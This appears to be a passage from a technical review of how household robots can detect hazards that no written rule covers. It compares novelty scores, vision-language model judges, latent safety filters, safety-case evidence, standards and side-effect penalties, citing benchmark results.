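In a two-stage design, a fast novelty score checks every scene and passes the unusual ones to a slower vision-language model (VLM), which judges whether they are dangerous. This design comes from work on self-driving cars and other robots. In *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*, Elhafsi and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a description of what a robot's camera saw and asked whether anything in it could mislead the robot. One of their examples was a truck carrying traffic lights, which could make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily even if it recognised both the truck and the lights correctly.

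Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, run a fast check before the slow one. The fast check turns the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for normal scenes, much as feature-distance methods do for images. If this check flags the scene as unusual, a larger language model assesses whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback plan. While the larger model runs, the robot makes only movements that keep its fallback plans possible.

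The simpler alternative is to run the VLM on every scene. The table shows what each design would do in the kitchen if the VLM recognised every danger that the camera could show:

| Scene | Hazard? | Novelty score alone | Novelty score, then VLM | VLM on every scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | no | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Birthday balloon | no | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Swollen battery | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
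| Tea towel on lit hob | yes | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Bleach in a lemonade bottle | yes | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

The two-stage design gets rid of the alarm about the balloon, but it misses the towel because the novelty score never passes that scene on. Its error rates are products:

`recall = share of hazards passed on × share of those the VLM calls dangerous`

`false-alarm rate = share of harmless scenes passed on × share of those the VLM calls dangerous`

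A second stage therefore cannot raise the novelty score's recall. It can only remove false alarms, and how many it removes depends on how often the VLM labels a harmless new thing dangerous.

### Telling odd from dangerous

Indukuri and colleagues tested whether VLMs can distinguish hazards from anomalies. Their 610 generated images show scenes that are safe, only anomalous, only hazardous, or both anomalous and hazardous, and they used equal numbers from each class. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and three Mistral models of different sizes. For each image, the model had to give one yes-or-no label for hazard and another for anomaly.

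They tried three styles of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with four worked examples (one from each class), and a series of steps that asked about hazards, then about anomalies, then for the final labels. These are the hazard results for Gemini 3 Flash. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the images were hazardous.

| Prompt | Recall | Precision | Harmless images flagged |
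|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 89% | 77% | 27% |
| Four worked examples | 88% | 82% | 19% |
| Separate steps | 96% | 73% | 36% |

Indukuri and colleagues summarise precision and recall with the F1 score:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

With worked examples, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.85 (2 × 0.82 × 0.88 / 1.70), the highest hazard score in the study. The F1 scale is misleading, though, because a model that called every image hazardous would still score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The best F1 for anomalies was 0.74, not far above that.

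Hamming loss scores both labels together as the share of individual labels that are wrong. Each image has two labels, so one wrong label in every two images gives a loss of 0.25. Gemini 3 Flash with worked examples again had the lowest loss, 0.23. Its precision and recall imply that it got about 16% of the hazard labels and 31% of the anomaly labels wrong. The people who labelled the images also agreed less often about anomalies than about hazards. This is a reason to detect novelty with a score that uses a reference set from the home rather than with a VLM, which has no record of what is normal there.

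The study concludes that VLMs often mistake oddness for danger. That seems likely, but the published scores don't separate false alarms about odd scenes from those about ordinary ones. Half of the harmless images were odd. When given worked examples, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 39% of these odd images if they accounted for all its false alarms, or 19% if its false alarms were spread evenly across the harmless images. A two-stage design depends on the false-alarm rate for odd scenes, because the novelty stage passes the VLM mostly harmless odd scenes.

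The results may not carry over to homes, because many of the images show other places. The researchers also dropped any image whose labels they could not agree on, which makes the test easier than real life. Stronger models have appeared since. Scores mostly fell when the models received a paragraph describing the image instead of the image itself, so a robot should probably send the VLM the picture.

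### Asking two questions instead of one

*Better safe than sorry?* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) had already described over-warning, calling it an overreaction problem. Its VERI collection has 100 images of dangerous scenes and 100 of safe ones, and its prompt asks only whether a scene is dangerous. Indukuri and colleagues ran their own prompts on the same images and counted "anomalous but not hazardous" as safe. In one safe image, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood and raised a false alarm.

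The prompt with instructions alone was significantly more accurate on average than Choi and colleagues' prompt (*p* = 0.0022). A likely reason is that the new prompt gave the model a separate label for oddness, so the model did not have to label odd things as dangerous. However, it also defined a hazard more narrowly, as something that would realistically cause immediate harm in normal use, which could explain part of the improvement.

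The prompt with worked examples gave the best hazard scores on the team's own images but did poorly on VERI. A builder who tunes a prompt on one set of images should therefore test it again on images from homes.

### Misses and false alarms in household scenes

Lu and colleagues tested HomeGuard, a version of the open model Qwen3-VL with extra training, on 512 dangerous scenes and 272 safe ones. These tests are closer to what a home robot needs, because each picture comes with a chore the robot is about to do. HomeGuard draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and any nearby objects that could make the chore dangerous before judging the danger.

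| Model | Dangerous scenes flagged | Danger correctly named | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 39% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 33% | 33% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91% | 75% | 13% |

The first three models flagged almost the same share of dangerous scenes, so recall alone would make them look equally good. They differed in how often they flagged safe scenes and in how often they named the right danger. GPT-4o mini named the wrong danger in more than half of the dangerous scenes it flagged. A robot that acted on such a warning might move the wrong object and then carry on.

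Rewarding accurate boxes mainly reduced false alarms. A smaller version of HomeGuard trained without that reward flagged 91% of dangerous scenes, compared with 90% for the normal version, but it also flagged 42% of safe scenes instead of 22%.

HomeGuard's 13% is probably partly due to training on pictures made in the same way as the test pictures. On two outside collections, HomeGuard-8B flagged 25% and 31% of the safe cases, while Gemini 3 Pro flagged 11% and 32%.

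*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with less clear results, asked 22 VLMs 1,707 questions about indoor hazards. On the 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a scene contained a hazard, accuracy ranged from 27% to 91%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 83% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 34%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The results don't separate missed hazards from false alarms, so they don't show which error Gemini 2.5 Pro made more often.

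Training on similar questions raised a small model's accuracy from 71% to 91% on yes-or-no questions and from 63% to 96% on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, where the model has to find the hazards without any options, the gain was 10.4 points when GPT-4o marked the answers and 2.4 points when human raters did. Open-ended questions are the better guide to unnamed hazards, because the writer of a multiple-choice question must already have thought of any hazard listed as an option.

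### What these rates mean in the kitchen

The table combines HomeGuard-8B's rates with the earlier kitchen example, which assumes a perfect novelty detector. In that example, 14,400 checks a month include 300 harmless new things and one hazard, and half of all hazards look new.

| Design | Recall | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 50% | 10 a day | 1 in 600 |
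| Novelty score, then VLM | 45% | 1.3 a day | 1 in 88 |
| VLM on every check | 91% | 63 a day | 1 in 2,080 |

Running the VLM on every check catches twice as many hazards as the two-stage design, but it raises nearly 50 times as many false alarms. The VLM's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to 0.27% to match the two-stage design's 39 false alarms a month.

The real difference may be smaller, because HomeGuard's safe scenes include edited copies of dangerous ones, which are harder to judge than a mug on a worktop, and because repeated alarms about one object would merge into a single episode. The two-stage design could also do worse than in the table if VLMs flag odd things more often than ordinary ones. The choice between the designs depends on how often a VLM raises false alarms over several weeks in an ordinary home, and there seem to be no published measurements of this.

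A builder could send the VLM a picture of every new thing and also one ordinary picture an hour. At HomeGuard's rate, the eight hourly pictures would add about one false alarm a day. They would probably reveal a trailing cable, but they could easily miss a towel that catches fire within minutes.

Another option is to consult the VLM before each chore, which is how HomeGuard is meant to work. This would catch some dangers that the robot is about to create, such as lighting a burner next to a bottle of oil, but not a pan that somebody else has left on the heat. For 20 chores a day, HomeGuard's 13% false-alarm rate would mean two or three needless warnings.

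### Alarms about objects that often occur together

A VLM must consider how objects are arranged if it is to flag the towel on the hob but not every towel in the kitchen. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, use such arrangements when they judge danger. The test used construction sites, where an excavator can strike a worker who stands too close.

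Zhou edited photographs to make 355 pairs, each showing the same site, excavator and worker, with the worker near the machine in one picture and well clear of it in the other. The models flagged 74% and 100% of the safe pictures. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's rate fell to 11%, so the excavator alone was not causing most of the alarms.

The models had not failed to register the distance. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations could separate near from far with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models also gave the near picture a higher hazard score than the far one in 79% and 73% of pairs. Zhou describes the score as a sum:

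`score = b + Δ × r`

Here *r* is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if not, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and *b* is the average score of the far pictures. The model answers "hazard" when the score is above zero. If *b* is 2 and Δ is 1, the far picture scores 2 and the near one scores 3, so the model flags both. In the tests, adding a worker anywhere in the picture raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the excavator did, and InternVL's score 3.2 times as much.

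In this example, a threshold of 2.5 would separate the two pictures. Real scores vary from scene to scene, so a single threshold corrects only some of the errors. Zhou did better by feeding the model's internal information about distance into the decision. At the same recall, this cut Qwen's false alarms from 64% to 42% of the safe pictures.

If household objects have the same effect, a VLM could flag a tea towel on its rail whenever the hob is lit, or a knife in its block whenever a child is in the room. The models in this test were small, and the prompt asked about the risk of an excavator striking a worker, which may have made a yes answer more likely. A builder can check for the problem by testing the VLM on photographs of the same objects in safe and dangerous arrangements. If the VLM also flags most of the safe arrangements, high recall on the dangerous ones is little evidence that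 it can tell the two apart.

### Warnings at the wrong time

A correct warning can still come too early or too late. *HomeSafe-Bench* measures timing with 438 videos in which a household robot does something unsafe. Annotators marked when the robot visibly began heading towards harm and when the harm became unavoidable. The best time to warn is after the first moment and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

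| System | Warned too early | Warned at the best time | Warned later or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 60% |

Vo and Phung's transition surprise peaked only once harm was visible, whereas most of these VLMs tended to warn before the robot had done anything dangerous. An early warning isn't necessarily wrong, since a robot carrying a knife towards a child is dangerous before it gets close. But every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so there is no false-alarm rate for safe activity, and a model that warned at the start of any video would look much the same as one that had foreseen the danger.

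The benchmark's creators also built HD-Guard, another two-stage design. Its fast stage is a small VLM that labels each frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once, and yellow sends the scene to a larger VLM while the small one keeps monitoring. Because the fast stage checks for danger, it can send the larger VLM a familiar scene, such as the towel on the hob, that a novelty score would miss.

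The average delay was 3.1 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for a large model working alone, but the robot should still slow down while it waits. The larger VLM receives only the last two frames, so in one case it missed a hazard because the evidence had appeared earlier in the video.

ASIMOV-v2, a safety benchmark from Google DeepMind (Jindal and colleagues, 2025), also uses video. According to HomeSafe-Bench, ASIMOV-v2 covers physical dangers in general and has too little variety in household robot behaviour to test this kind of monitoring.

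*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) measured the timing of VLMs' danger judgements on recordings of real robots moving among people and obstacles. Three open VLMs labelled 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, mostly cases where the robot came too close to someone or something.

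The best settings produced a warning before 84 of the 86 events. To count as usable, though, a warning had to leave the robot time to react and brake, and it could not come too early. Even with an allowance of five seconds beyond the time needed to stop, no setting gave more than 19 usable warnings. At the setting that gave 19, another 49 warnings came too early and 11 too late, and the model missed the other 7 events.

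The 84 warnings are therefore weak evidence that the model can predict these events, because a model that often answers "potentially unsafe" will do so at some point before nearly every event. The overall accuracy is also easy to misread, because the best model labelled 73% of frames correctly, but a program that always answered "safe" would have been right on 72%. None of the models recognised more than about 1% of the unsafe frames.

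The models were small, and the only hazards were collisions and near-collisions. A distance sensor and a written rule would be simpler and faster for those.

### How far general knowledge can replace a list

Some evidence suggests that language models can point out hazards without a list of what to look for. In *Hazards in Daily Life?*, Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of simulated rooms without telling it what was wrong, and asked for possible problems and solutions. Although nobody had written a rule about folding knives, one of its answers was that a folding knife on a table could cut someone and should go in a storage box.

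However, language models had also invented the hazards in those rooms, so the test could not include a hazard that such models fail to generate. When the researchers asked a single model for dangerous situations, it kept producing variations on putting scissors away. They got more variety by having several copies of the model play roles such as a gardener, an engineer and a homemaker, and build on each other's suggestions. If a builder has a VLM write the list of hazards in advance, that list will probably have gaps too.

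Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that VLMs often have the relevant knowledge but do not apply it to the right objects. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, without extra training, using different kinds of help:

| Help given to the model | Dangerous scenes flagged | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 29% |
| A list of safety principles | 71% | 36% |
| Boxes around the relevant objects | 85% | 23% |

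The list of principles raised recall only a little and increased false alarms, while the boxes raised recall and reduced false alarms. The boxes came from the correct answers, which a robot would not have, and they may have given away which scenes were dangerous. Even so, the model must already have known a lot about household dangers to flag 85% of the dangerous scenes for good reasons.

A VLM can therefore probably make up for many missing rules when the hazard is visible and people have often described it. Swollen batteries meet both conditions, although none of these tests reports separate results for them. A VLM is less likely to recognise a hazard from a product released after it was trained. A better VLM would not help with dangers that a single picture doesn't show, such as bleach in a lemonade bottle or a pan left too long on the heat.

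Average scores can also hide gaps in what a VLM recognises. In the TSHA collection, electrical hazards and slips, trips and falls account for 59% of the labelled hazards, while the category for children and other vulnerable people accounts for 0.6%. A model could miss every hazard in that category and its average would hardly change, so a builder who wants to protect a child needs to test for those hazards separately.

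Recognising a danger is also not enough to make the robot act safely. Lu and colleagues gave HomeGuard's warnings to a planning model on IS-Bench's simulated household tasks. The share of attempts that finished the task rose from 61% to 74%, and the share that finished it safely rose from 30% to 46%. The robot still finished the task unsafely in 28% of attempts, compared with 32% without the warnings.

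## Whether an anomaly score can replace a missing safety rule

When a VLM identifies a danger, a builder can turn its answer into a rule for the shield. A novelty score gives the builder much less information. The knife rule, `G ¬(child_near ∧ holding_knife)`, specifies what the robot must not do and when, so the remedy is to put the knife down. A score of 0.8 for the swollen battery doesn't specify an action, a condition or a remedy. The same score could apply to a battery the robot shouldn't press on, a puddle it shouldn't drive through, or a heater it should switch off because it is scorching a curtain.

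Residents can also read the knife rule and object to it, but they can't work out what the robot will avoid from an anomaly-score threshold of 0.6. What it avoids also changes whenever the reference set changes.

### Staying close to a safe past

There is still a serious argument for using the score in place of a missing safety rule. If a robot has worked in a home for months without hurting anyone, "stay close to what has happened before" looks like a safety rule nobody had to write. It would exclude the swollen battery and any other danger absent from those months.

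The argument is valid under certain conditions. Let *h(x)* be the safety margin of a situation *x*, with harm possible when it reaches zero. Suppose every situation in the reference set has a margin of at least *m*, and the margin falls by at most *L* for each unit of distance *d(x)* from the nearest reference situation:

`h(x) ≥ m − L × d(x)`

Every situation closer than *m* / *L* is then safe. If *m* is 2 and *L* is 0.5, the robot is safe as long as its distance score stays below 4. The builder needs only the values of *m* and *L*, not a list of hazards.

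But there may be no usable *L*. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze that contained a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The camera image showed the block, but the features from the network that planned the ball's route barely changed when the block moved. In those features, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between scenes from different pairs. Safety can therefore change completely over almost no distance, so staying close to safe examples offers no protection.

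A second network, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, did detect the block. A filter using its features made the right decision on both scenes in 86% of pairs. But the labels required someone to decide beforehand that touching a block was a failure.

The margin *m* is also uncertain, because the robot may have avoided accidents by luck. If it has made 100 passes by a pan handle that sticks out over the edge of the hob and never knocked it, the chance of knocking it on each pass could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

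The argument works best when the reference set is safe and broad and the robot has a fallback with only minor drawbacks. A robot vacuum cleaner could reasonably keep to floor it has crossed hundreds of times, in daylight and lamplight, with the chairs in different places. If a patch looks different, the robot can leave it dirty. The argument is much weaker for a robot that has to unpack shopping or carry a full kettle. It also doesn't cover hazards that look familiar, such as a pan left on the heat.

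### Novelty as a proposition

Instead of replacing the specification, the builder can add novelty to it. Let the proposition `novel` be true when any object within a metre of the robot scores above the threshold, and let `clear` be true when the robot is at least 30 centimetres from every such object. A first attempt at a rule might be:

`G (novel → slow ∧ clear)`

This means "whenever something nearby is new, move slowly and keep clear of it". It has the same problem as the original knife rule. An object's score can pass the threshold when the camera gets a better view, and by then the robot may already be holding the object. If the shield's model includes that possibility, the shield will block the robot from ever touching anything.

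The rule therefore has to give the robot time to respond:

`G (novel → X slow)`

`G (novel → F≤5 clear)`

X means "at the next step", and F≤5 means "within five steps". The second rule can still be impossible to guarantee. If the model allows new objects to appear on every side, such as shopping bags at both ends of a narrow kitchen, the robot may have nowhere to go. The builder then has to limit what the model allows or accept a weaker response, such as slowing down and letting go.

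Adding `novel` gives the kitchen robot up to 32 labels instead of 16. The worktop with only crumbs and the worktop with a swollen battery can now have different labels, so the shield can treat them differently. This improvement depends on the battery scoring above the threshold.

The shield guarantees the response once `novel` is true, provided the surroundings behave as its model allows. It doesn't guarantee that a hazard will make `novel` true. For a tea towel on a lit hob, `novel` may stay false, and the shield then acts exactly as it did before. The protection is roughly a product:

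`share of harm prevented = recall × share of harm the response prevents`

Suppose half of hazards look new to the robot. If slowing down prevents 10% of the harm from those hazards, a rule that slows the robot prevents 5% of the total harm. If keeping clear prevents 80%, a rule that keeps the robot clear prevents 40% of the total. A proof about the shield can't improve the share of hazards that look new or the share of harm that the response prevents. The builder can improve them afterwards by using alarms to find missing rules, such as a rule about swollen batteries.

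### Steering away from unfamiliar predictions

A robot that responds only once something new is nearby may respond too late. The UNISafe filter, introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), looks ahead using a world model. This network compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each possible action.

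World models can be badly wrong about unfamiliar situations. When a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, one model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the crash.

Seo and colleagues therefore train five or ten small networks to make the same prediction and measure how much they disagree. Each network forecasts a bell curve, and *H* measures how spread out a forecast is:

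`u = H(average of the forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)`

Suppose two networks' predictions of a block's position are 4 centimetres apart. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, *u* is 0.67. If each has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, *u* is 0.12, because the forecasts overlap and both already cover a wide range of positions. If the forecasts are identical, *u* is zero. The score is meant to pick out situations missing from the training data, not inherently random ones.

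The filter treats a predicted situation as a failure if it resembles a labelled failure or if *u* exceeds a threshold *ε*:

`margin = min( failure margin, κ × (ε − u) )`

The failure margin comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples, and *κ* is a positive constant. The filter then looks for situations from which the robot can no longer avoid a negative margin. Leaving out a discount for the distant future, the value of a situation is:

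`V(now) = min( margin(now), best over actions of V(next) )`

If *V* is negative, the robot will reach a failure or an unfamiliar situation whatever it does. When the robot's intended action leads to a value near or below zero, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest value. This works much like a shield, except that a network learns which situations to avoid and there is no proof that it has learned correctly.

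Seo and colleagues set the threshold with held-out runs similar to the training data. In the main simulation, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new run of the same kind exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms but not misses, because the calibration data contain nothing labelled as unfamiliar. The limit is also loose for a home, since 5% of the kitchen robot's 480 daily checks would be 24 false alarms.

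In the first test, the training data came from 1,000 car runs that never entered the forbidden area. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A slightly higher threshold cut the share of unsafe states it caught to 43%. Novelty can therefore replace a missing rule when the unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, as they were by design in this test.

Another car test also had safe but unfamiliar areas outside the map. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the novelty penalty there, because it would have made the filter too cautious. For a home robot, someone would have to switch off the penalty for every harmless unfamiliar object, such as a balloon or a lamp.

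The next test comes closest to asking whether novelty can be the only rule. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, starting from 1,000 random positions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
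| Labelled failures and novelty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained only on successes had no examples of failure, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. It prevented about a third of the failures, while the combined filter prevented about half. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% with no filter, 46% with the success-only filter and 22% with the combined one. The success-only filter had half as much training data, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, novelty detection seems to work better alongside examples of known failures than in place of them.

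Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm playing Jenga replay 50 sequences of movements that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the combined filter and in 82% with a filter that used only labelled failures. Because the test replayed only failures, it couldn't show how often the filter would interrupt safe play. The tower's layout was also fixed. They say the filter can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different layout, though it can detect that the layout is unfamiliar and stop.

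Later work found that the networks can all agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car went 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that long predictions tend to drift back towards familiar situations, so disagreement shrinks even as the prediction gets further from reality.

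Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows, and becomes more cautious when the two differ. It steered the car away from the obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its camera images, but it often stalled because it kept treating the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter failed slightly more often but finished more tasks. However, it reacts only when something differs from its prediction, so it could miss a swollen battery that lies on the worktop as predicted until the robot presses on it.

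### What a builder can claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A builder who adds novelty detection to a robot could support these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The robot slows down after an alarm | The shield's proof | The surroundings behave as the model allows |
| False alarms stay below a set rate | Calibration on harmless data | The home resembles the calibration data |
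| The detector misses no more than a set share of hazards | Tests on sampled hazards | Hazards in the home have the same mix as the sample |

The claim about misses is the hardest to support. If the detector misses each hazard with probability *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time gives a 95% upper bound:

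`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n`

The rule of three, which also gave the earlier bound on false-alarm rates, lets the builder claim a miss rate below about 1% if the detector catches all 300 test hazards.

The trials have to be independent and a random sample of the hazards that the claim covers. Suppose a share *q* of the hazards in real homes are unlike anything in the test. In the worst case the detector misses all of them, and the bound becomes:

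`miss rate in the home ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q`

If *q* is 10%, 300 perfect trials give a bound of 10.9%, and three million give 10%. More trials of the same kinds can't lower *q*, and nobody knows its value for unnamed hazards. Testing more kinds helps, but slowly. If a detector catches all of ten randomly chosen kinds, its chance of missing an eleventh could still be as high as 26%. Even that figure is optimistic, because a tester can't choose at random from kinds that nobody has thought of.

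The results of Mootz and colleagues show that a filter can meet its overall error limit and still often miss one kind of hazard. They set each filter's threshold to accept no more than about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter using the planning network's features accepted 1.8% overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Walls must have caused most of the collisions, so the filter met its overall limit even though its features contained little information about the block. In a home where blocks caused most of the danger, the same filter would accept far more than 2% of dangerous actions.

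The calibration method also needs at least 49 examples of dangerous actions to support a 2% limit, and collecting that many for unnamed hazards would take a long time.

Trials in real homes are better evidence about unnamed hazards, because those hazards then occur at their natural rate. The builder can count harmful incidents without listing what might cause them. To show that a robot causes harm less often than once in ten years, the builder needs about 10,950 days without an incident, such as 30 days in each of 365 homes. Month-long trials would not reveal hazards that take longer to develop, and a major software update could make the evidence out of date.

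### Unknown hazards in safety standards

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situations. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied testing and monitoring on the road, then must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

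A hazardous scenario is "unknown" if the developers haven't thought of it, even if a detector scores it as normal. A tea towel on a lit hob could be one example. A novelty detector can help developers find some unknown scenarios, but a lack of alarms isn't evidence that few remain.

ISO 13482 is the closest standard for home robots. The *Robotics* entry from DIN, the German standards body, lists the 2014 edition as covering personal care robots and the revision as covering service robots. As of June 2026, ISO had registered the revision's final draft for formal approval but had not published it. The general requirements in ISO's 2024 draft cover named topics such as batteries, extreme temperatures, collisions, and "autonomous decisions and actions". For most topics, they include safe design, protective measures, information for users, and checks that the measures work. A builder could present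 novelty detection as a protective measure, but would still have to identify the hazards it protects against.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that their use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### Other ways to cover unwritten rules

Several other methods also try to protect against dangers that the specification leaves out. Each can catch hazards that a novelty detector misses, and the reverse is also true:

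| Method | Catches, though novelty may miss it | Misses, though novelty may catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic hazard analysis | A pan left too long on the heat | A faulty gadget sold after the analysis |
| Penalty for side effects | The robot knocking an everyday mug off the worktop | A new heater scorching a curtain |
| Preferences inferred from the home | The robot moving bleach from a high shelf to a low cupboard | A swollen battery that the family has left on the worktop |

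In a systematic hazard analysis, a team works through everything the robot does and asks how each step could go wrong. One common method, the hazard and operability study, uses prompts such as "more", "late" and "other than". When the team applies "late" to "take the pan off the heat", it identifies the danger of burning oil and can then write a rule with a time limit. Hazard analysis is probably the best way to cover familiar dangers, because it doesn't depend on anything looking unusual. But the team can analyse only the objects and uses it can imagine, and the analysis becomes outdated as people buy new things.

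A side-effect penalty discourages the robot from changing things unnecessarily. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues penalise actions that make situations harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot gets a penalty for breaking a vase because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole.

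Turner and colleagues use a similar idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They give the robot a set of extra goals and measure how an action *a* changes its ability to achieve each one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as a distance from doing nothing, which, before scaling, is:

`penalty = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |`

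*Q_i(s, a)* is how well the robot could still achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. If one goal is to put a mug on a shelf, nudging the mug might lower *Q* from 0.90 to 0.88, a penalty of 0.02. Knocking it onto the floor would lower *Q* to 0, a penalty of 0.90. The goals don't have to be well chosen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, in simple simulated environments, randomly generated goals were enough to make agents avoid side effects that nobody had specified.

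The penalty applies to familiar objects as much as to new ones, which is its main advantage over novelty detection. But the robot needs a model that correctly predicts what its actions will do. If the model doesn't predict that pressing on a swollen battery could start a fire, there is no penalty for pressing on it. The penalty doesn't cover dangers that the robot didn't cause, such as the heater scorching the curtain, because it is based on a comparison with doing nothing. It also discourages changes that people want, such as cracking an egg.

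Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. They start from the observation that people have already arranged their home to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they care about. Their algorithm considers the ways the residents could have acted before the robot arrived and finds the preferences *θ* that make the current state *s₀* most probable:

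`θ* = the θ that maximises p(s₀ | θ)`

Suppose a resident has crossed a room 20 times, with a vase in the middle. If the resident didn't care about the vase and had a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would have about a 12% chance of still being whole. If the resident cared about the vase and always avoided it, it would certainly be whole, so an intact vase is about eight times as probable if the resident cares about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated a home's initial state as one of many kinds of human choice from which a robot can learn.

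In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty for any change. All three methods protected a vase in the middle of a room. In a room with a moving toy train, the simpler penalty made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train would stop changing position. In another world, the train needed a new battery to keep running. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up the new battery, but the algorithm inferred that the resident wanted the train to run, so the robot replaced the train's battery.

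The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route the resident would sensibly have taken. There, the vase was just as likely to be intact whether or not the resident cared about it, so the robot walked through it on the way to its goal. Both penalties protected the vase. A novelty detector would have helped only if the vase was missing from its reference set.

The algorithm also assumes that residents have arranged their home the way they want it, so it can mistake a hazard for something they want. If a family has left a swollen battery on the worktop for weeks, that is weak evidence that they want it there. The researchers chose by hand which features of each world the algorithm could consider, including the number of broken vases. If nobody had listed swollen batteries as a feature, the algorithm could not infer any preference about them.
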